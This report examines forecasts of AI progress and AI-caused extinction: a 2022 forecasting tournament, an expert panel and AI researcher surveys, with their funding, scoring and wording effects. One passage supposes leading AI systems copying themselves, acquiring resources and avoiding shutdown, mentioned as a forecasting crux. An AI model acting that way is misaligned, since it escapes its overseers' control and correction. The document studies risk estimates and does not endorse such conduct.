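In the first round, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. In the second, they joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organizers then merged the teams so the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last round, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

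All participants answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe. They also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and the cost of the largest AI training run. They had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. The final forecasts date from October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

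For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organizers set aside part of their grant to pay bonuses under a proper scoring rule. They also gave prizes for good explanations. For later dates they used a form of reciprocal scoring, the method Karger and colleagues had proposed in March 2022. Participants first gave their own probability, which earned no reward. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned rewards for coming close.

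Part of the evidence for this method comes from an earlier experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. A third of them had no incentive to be accurate, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. This shows that the method can make people try harder on short-range questions, but the experiment did not test it on long-range ones.

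The method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions. Suppose an AI researcher believes the risk of extinction is 10% and expects superforecasters to say 0.5%. The researcher should predict 0.5%, and the reward will be the same whether or not the 10% is right. The researcher would earn nothing for an unpublished discovery that justified the higher figure unless the superforecasters also knew about it.

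Superforecasters scored higher than experts on this task, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so either familiarity or good judgment could explain their advantage.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 0.088% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. A sponsor who gave these people's answers extra weight would get a more reassuring estimate, without any evidence yet that they are better at long-range forecasting. The organizers' headline figures avoid this problem because they come from the unrewarded answers, but forecasters therefore had no financial incentive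 to make them accurate.

### The forecasts

These are the tournament's final median forecasts for outcomes by 2100. The expert column gives forecasts from specialists in each risk, except in the totals, which cover experts from every field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
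| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. But both groups gave a chance of about 0.004% that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes would end humanity by 2100. Forecasters have a long record of such natural events to work from, and no similar record for AI.

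The end date affected the estimates even more than the choice of forecaster did. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of causing extinction by 2030. They put the chance at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, which is 3,800 times their estimate for 2030.

Part of their optimism came from doubt that very powerful AI would arrive soon. In an exit survey, the organizers asked participants to forecast the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that could replace human labor, or transform the economy as profoundly, existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts who replied.

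The way a question was presented could affect the answers even more. The organizers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was at first 2%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. When the organizers asked again after showing people the odds of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, the median fell 600,000-fold, to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest odds on the list, because when the organizers removed the smallest examples, several chose the lowest that remained.

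Karger said the team had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, and many of the experts already had firm views, so the effect would probably be smaller. But it would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller to matter less than the gap between the two groups. The background reading on AI may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

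### Four months of argument

The institute's September 2023 post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* reports that the organizers had expected argument to bring forecasts closer together. The forecasts converged only slightly. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

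Even that movement may not have come from persuasion. Many experts dropped out, so the group answering at the end differed from the one that started, and Karger thinks news about AI safety could also have reassured some experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. They also found that people who saw a high risk from AI overestimated how high others would put the long-run risk.

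The format was partly to blame. Participants typed comments on a website instead of talking, and many were tired by the time the two groups met. Karger, who followed the exchanges, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." One superforecaster felt that the discussion was finished after a couple of weeks, and would have dropped most of the 59 questions to concentrate on a few central disagreements. In hindsight, Karger would also have asked fewer questions.

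### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the organizers could compare both groups' forecasts with the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

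The AI questions covered three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY) and the date when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
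|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed recent news. The Berkeley professor who commissioned Hypermind's benchmark contest noted that, in the tournament's first round, the superforecasters thought the best MATH score in 2024 was very unlikely to exceed 55%. In July 2022, around the time they answered, a Google model raised the record from 7% to 50%. The AI experts may simply have heard about that result sooner.

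The climate questions give a reason to doubt that the experts are also the better guide to AI risk. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. The climate experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

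The organizers also hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well share a view of the distant future. On this evidence they don't, since the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. The test was weak because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simply predicting no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. Still, the participants' records give a funder no basis for preferring the 3% estimate to the 0.38% one.

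More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Leaving the decision to one person makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology.

### The $150,000 follow-up

Because open debate had failed, the institute tried a more structured approach. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk and identify the views and arguments behind their disagreement. The foundation classified the grant under risks from advanced AI.

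The project had 22 participants. The concerned group were all experts, and the skeptical group were mainly superforecasters. After participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from about 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's had risen from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, so these numbers don't measure how common either view is.

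The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point in expectation. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the skeptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave this only a 1% chance of happening, and the increase multiplied by that chance is less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

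Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. That question covered a wider range of disasters than extinction, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Even so, the groups' risk estimates were much closer for the next thousand years than for this century, where they differed more than a hundredfold, so the time horizon a sponsor chooses affects how much disagreement the forecasts show.

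### Did the funder's circle supply the answers?

The experts' ties to effective altruism may lead readers to suspect that Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts from people who already shared its worries. The foundation has close links to the movement, and the organizers recruited partly through organizations that already worked on existential risk. Someone who thought extinction from AI was absurd would have had little reason to join such an organization or spend four months on the tournament. A broader group of AI specialists might well have given a lower median forecast.

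Attending a meetup is weak evidence of influence, because it does not make someone a grantee and people who already fear extinction are more likely to go. The experts also disagreed with superforecasters about things other than danger. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Experts who expect AI to change the world that much could reasonably expect more risk too. The most direct test would compare AI experts who had attended meetups with those who hadn't, but the tournament started with 32 AI experts and many dropped out, so the test could detect only a large difference.

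The superforecasters' answers count against the idea that the foundation's money bought alarming forecasts. Few superforecasters had been to a meetup, and the organizers published their much lower figures beside the experts'. Including them would have been a poor choice if the foundation had wanted only support for its concerns. The superforecasters were closer to Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified them, than to the foundation, but his institute still published the accuracy check, which showed that they did worse than the experts on AI questions.

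Superforecasters did not reject the foundation's priorities, either, despite the low probabilities they gave. The organizers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and each gave AI the largest share. In the exit survey, superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. A foundation deciding where to spend its next dollar could cite either group to support more work on AI.

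### Back to the foundation

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on better benchmarks cites the tournament, and the institute's chief executive says the tournament's benchmark forecasts partly inspired the call. AI then improved on the existing tests even faster than the forecasters had expected, which strengthened the case for harder tests.

The foundation was thus paying for forecasts, acting on them, and then paying for new tests that could supply the next round of forecasting questions. A funder who wants useful forecasts should hope for this, but it also means that one organization's idea of what is worth measuring can shape both the evidence about AI and the predictions of that evidence.

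Other researchers have relied on the figures too. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though it acknowledges that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. The organizers later moved away from the format. They planned to survey 100 experts for a study of nuclear risk without months of online debate, and in November 2025 the institute introduced a standing panel of AI experts.

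## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute learned from its 2022 tournament that months of online debate rarely changed anyone's mind. Its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), leaves debate out. Roughly once a month, panelists answer five or six questions on their own, explain their reasoning in writing and receive a fee. The first survey began in June 2025. The institute announced the panel that November and intends to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

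Asking the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the first such comparison, for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The tournament could not show this as clearly, because half its experts dropped out.

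### Two sets of grants

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy granted the institute $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel of experts who would forecast AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. The foundation classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, although it named no particular danger in the grant description.

Four months later, the institute received far more money for its work in general. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists two grants totaling $10,080,000 over three years, for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and early warning signs. The foundation classified these grants under forecasting, so someone who went by the labels alone would get the two purposes nearly backward. Murphy and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy and a second funder, Craig Falls, but don't say how much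 of the panel's budget came from each.

### Finding the experts

The institute wanted the people officials would be most likely to consult about AI. Computer scientists qualified through their citations or highly rated conference papers. Economists qualified through membership in a well-known panel of American economists or research on technology and growth. In industry, the institute looked for contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it listed 62 think tanks and research groups and picked up to five researchers at random from each. Invitees could also nominate others, and the institute asked them for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

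After several rounds of additions, the lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed a survey. The completion rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. The panel's other 59 experts presumably came in by other routes, such as nominations.

Those who joined also differed from those who didn't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with only 14% of the people they had first set out to invite. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The definition of a tie to effective altruism was deliberately broad, and included working on AI safety or for an employer that had received money from the movement. Even so, the overrepresentation of people with such ties is awkward for a panel whose main funder has close links to effective altruism.

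The institute corrected for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, which lowered the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share from top labs to 16%. The main results barely changed, which is good evidence that the excess of effective altruists didn't produce the panel's medians. It is weaker evidence about the labs, because weighting works only if the few lab employees who answered think like the many who didn't. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so those questions may lack answers from the people who know most about them.

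The panel is only partly free from the financial incentives that may affect what industry leaders say in public, although Murphy and colleagues describe it as free from them. Of the 339 experts, 76 work in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Many of them presumably have a financial interest in how AI turns out, even though they aren't speaking to investors when they fill in a survey.

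### What the panel pays

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, so the pay was about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. Since the superforecasters are the group with a record of accuracy, the institute is paying a premium for the experts' reputations and positions.

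If everyone answered twelve surveys a year, these fees would total about $870,000 a year. The $1,071,000 grant would cover less than 15 months of fees, not counting salaries or prizes. Actual participation is lower (23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first), but the panel has probably also needed money from the general grants or from Falls.

On top of the fees, panelists can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The institute uses proper scoring rules, including the Brier score for probabilities. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few forecasters can undo some of the benefit of these rules by encouraging people to exaggerate to stand out.

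### What the panel asks

By July 2026 the panel had completed ten surveys, which the institute calls waves.

| Wave | Main subject | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General AI progress | Best score on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030 |
| 2 | Scientific discovery | Whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 |
| 3 | Adoption and social impact | Private investment in AI by 2030 |
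| 4 | AI research and development | Capacity of very large data centers by 2030 |
| 5–7 | Security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics | When AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting |
| 8 | Timelines | Longest software task AI can reliably do by the end of 2026 |
| 9 | Major risks | Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 |
| 10 | Benefits | American life expectancy in 2100 |

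Seven of the ten waves were about how fast AI will progress and how people and businesses will use it. The other three covered security and geopolitics, benefits, and major risks. Even the wave on major risks, Wave 9, was mostly about harms well short of a global catastrophe. Its main subjects included cybercrime, authoritarian government, official restrictions on new models, and accidents or attacks that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Two of its questions were about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, one from any cause and one from AI. Each wave had five or six questions, so these two made up about 3% or 4% of the panel's total. Counting all of Wave 9 raises the share to about 10%.

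The panel's forecast horizons have lengthened. In the first four waves, the main results were for dates between 2025 and 2040, most often 2030. Each of the last three waves had at least one question that ran to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes wave 10, which covered both life expectancy in 2100 and how much Americans would value chatbots in 2026.

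This mix closely matches the purpose of the $1,071,000 grant, which was to forecast capabilities, adoption and economic impacts. But the match doesn't show that the foundation chose the questions. A grant description often summarizes what the applicant proposed, and Murphy and colleagues say they took ideas from research papers, forecasting platforms, their academic advisers and the panelists. The institute also tends to study risks in separate projects, for which it can recruit specialists in each risk. And a panel that rewards accuracy needs many questions about things somebody will measure soon, such as benchmark scores and investment.

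The institute has its own interests in some questions. In Wave 5, it asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that it runs. Good Judgment (2026), in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the institute's blog post had left out the nuance in its full report. Good Judgment also has an interest, because it maintains the list of superforecasters from which the institute recruited.

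### The wave on catastrophe

In Wave 9, panelists gave conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some other event has occurred. They estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe if AI progress by 2030 had been slow, and again if it had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
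|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimated risk for 2030 is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for the later dates it is five times as high. These ratios don't quite measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because respondents may have considered other ways in which a world with slow progress might differ, such as having had a financial crash or a war.

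The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The panel's median was lower, even for a world of rapid progress. Recruitment is one likely reason for the difference. The tournament recruited partly through groups that worked on existential risk, whereas the panel started from lists of prominent economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers. But the studies also took place nearly four years apart and used different formats, and the panel's experts come from several fields, so it is impossible to say how much recruitment contributed.

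### The case for paying experts directly

The institute's chief executive argues that prediction markets work poorly for three important kinds of forecast: those about the distant future, those about unlikely events, and those that depend on a policy or some other condition.

Prediction markets can misprice events that are both unlikely and far off. Suppose that in 2026 a contract paying $1 if a catastrophe happens by 2050 trades at 3 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1% can bet against it by putting up 97 cents, and will make at most 3 cents after 24 years. In a savings account paying 4% a year, the 97 cents would grow to about $2.49. Unless the exchange pays interest, the trader has no reason to correct the price, so it stays at three times their estimate.

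Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts. An official who wants to know how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks needs one forecast with the safeguard and one without. Only one of those conditions will occur, and prediction-market traders who bet on the other typically get their money back but earn nothing for the time it was tied up. Survey organizers can ask for both forecasts at once and pay respondents for their time.

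The chief executive's other arguments are more about how forecasts are used than how accurate they are. Traders who know something have a reason to keep quiet about it, whereas the panel pays people to explain their reasoning, and panelists wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Officials also can't easily cite a forecasting site in a government report, because its users aren't the sort of experts governments normally rely on. The chief executive concedes that this may be unfortunate.

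Paying people directly gets them to answer questions that traders would ignore, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Panelists receive the same $167 for a guess about catastrophe by 2100 as for a careful estimate, and nobody can award an accuracy prize for that question this century. The institute is considering rewards for predicting other people's forecasts, as in the tournament, but did not use them in the first three waves. It can also check only part of a conditional forecast, because it can't score answers about scenarios that don't happen.

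AI forecasters are also a cheaper alternative to human experts, since they don't have to be paid $167 to explain their reasoning. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the things they still have to prove they can do. If they succeed, the main reason left for paying human experts will be that officials trust humans more.

### The 23% that was not a probability

One of the panel's most quotable early results was wrong as first published. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

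The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, then worked out how much difference it could make.

Take a forecaster who really does think rapid progress has a 23% chance. Suppose she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have lived through. The average share she should expect is:

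0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The institute scores this kind of question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average outcome they expect. Her best answer is therefore 35%, although her probability is 23%. If the institute had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

If she had answered 23%, the same calculation in reverse would put her probability of rapid progress at (23 − 20) / (85 − 20), or less than 5%. But a panelist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, and thinks 23% of colleagues will call it rapid anyway, should also answer 23%.

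Many panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. Even the institute's footnote misdescribed the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The published 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two questions, and it can't be converted into the experts' probability of rapid progress.

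The odd wording came from the institute's wish to reward accuracy. No official statistic will show whether AI progress was "rapid," so the institute chose to decide the answer by a vote of its own panel. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that a stubborn panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still give a useful answer when asked to predict everyone else's verdict. titotal replied that a single number can't separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the panel, and suggested also asking for a plain probability, even if nobody could score it.

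Within weeks the institute corrected the paper and its forum announcement. Both now describe 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger said the mistake had no large effect on the paper's findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the paper. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, which many readers would most want to know about.

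The correction didn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that anyone who expected less progress than the slowest scenario had no option to choose. That scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

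The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a similar question more clearly. In Wave 8, it asked for the probability that more than half of panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. This is a real probability, but it is still about the panel's opinion. The heading in the institute's summary nevertheless reads "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100," which again presents a forecast of what panelists will think as a forecast of AGI itself.

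### Looking for people who expect a transformation

In 2026 the chief executive said they had been somewhat surprised by how few experts in industry, policy and other fields predicted the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and many AI safety researchers talk about. Because so few panelists expect such a transformation, the institute can't properly test whether they forecast better than people who expect gradual change. It plans to collect more forecasts from people who expect a transformation.

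In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model reached that score by solving five. Panelists who expected faster progress did better on this question, but they may still be wrong about an economic transformation or a catastrophe.

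The institute built the original panel from lists of jobs, publications and citations, so invitations didn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Choosing the new recruits for their views is fine for a contest between two camps, if the institute reports each camp separately. If it adds them to the general pool of experts, the median could move toward faster progress and higher risk even if no panelist has changed their mind.

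## The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest wave had 1,580 respondents who had published at leading AI venues, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and led to headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists, AI Impacts' respondents answer once for a flat fee, and nobody scores their answers.

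### Funding and recruitment

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves, lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of the research. Its acknowledgments list dozens of people who helped, including Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whose money supports the other fund, but the paper doesn't specify what each of them did. Most of the questions were the same as in 2016, which left little room for anyone to reshape them in 2023.

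The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

Before the main mailing, the team offered 5% of the researchers $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, so the payment works out to $188 an hour, not far below the $227 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts earn. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, mentions a figure of $100,000 for these payments in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

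### How wording moved the dates

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar views. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

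Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but point to differences in how they asked the two questions. People who got the occupations question began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a difficult case, they may have given a later date for all jobs than they otherwise would have. Only the people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

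A smaller change in format also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. On the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts combines the two because it doesn't know which is more accurate. An organization that used only one format would have published a date seven years earlier or ten years later than the combined estimate, and readers couldn't have known that the format made a difference.

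*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the further choices involved in analysing the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Another analyst could reasonably fit a different kind of curve or average the answers in another way.

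Changes between waves are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word. The forecast date for tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. Even with the question format that produced later dates, respondents in 2023 placed the milestone 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

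### Four questions about the worst outcomes

AI Impacts also varied its question about extinction, giving each respondent one of three versions at random. Nearly everyone also answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give these results for 2023 in the preprint of the same paper.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
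|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance of the same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of the same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

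The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the general question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. A sponsor could fairly summarize the first row as either "AI researchers say 5%" (the median) or "AI researchers say 16%" (the mean), and can choose between them after seeing the data.

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, as it also was in 2022. These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A sponsor who wanted a frightening number could get one by describing how the disaster happens, without surveying more pessimistic researchers.

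None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The first three include permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts added to cover any outcome that effectively ended humanity, even if some people survived. Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. AI experts in the existential risk tournament gave a median probability of 3% by 2100 for a narrower event.

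People might also write 5% when they mean "very unlikely." The tournament's experiment with lightning odds suggests that some members of the public did this. Grace doubts that this explains her result, since a researcher who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Her argument is reasonable for the median, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be better evidence.

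### The 85% who did not respond

Non-response bias can change a survey's result a great deal if worried researchers are more likely than others to reply. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 put the risk at 20% and 700 put it at 1%, and all who reply answer honestly. The true median is 1% and the true mean is 6.7%. If 30% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 90 worried answers and 70 unworried ones. The response rate is 16%, close to the real survey's, and the median rises to 20% and the mean to 11.7%.

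An audience at Harvard is an extreme example of how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event there gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' first version, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience also answered more than two years later and in a slightly different format.

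AI Impacts checked for this bias in several ways. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction does not come up until the third, so Grace thinks many of them left before reaching it.

The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These differences probably had little effect on the extinction figures, because industry and academic respondents had the same 5% median, and highly cited respondents were about as worried as other respondents. But people with the same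 job and number of citations can have different views on AI, so respondents' views could still differ from those of nonrespondents.

A better test is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, but it was still 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. The 5% headline therefore doesn't depend on people already preoccupied with AI risk. The means are less robust, since a small group with very high answers can raise a mean without moving the median.

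These checks make a large bias unlikely, but a modest one would be enough to lower the headline. On the general question, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The median for everyone invited would also fall below 5% if slightly more than 51% of the people who didn't respond held that view:

0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × 51.4% ≈ 50%

If the share of researchers who put the chance at 5% or more were nine percentage points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the overall share would fall to just under half. The team's checks can't rule out a difference that large. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently. A funder could pay for that test without changing the questions.

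### The dispute over effective altruist money

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that the survey leaned toward alarm. Critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism. Some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced how the survey's questions were framed.

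Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that AI would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracted from more urgent problems.

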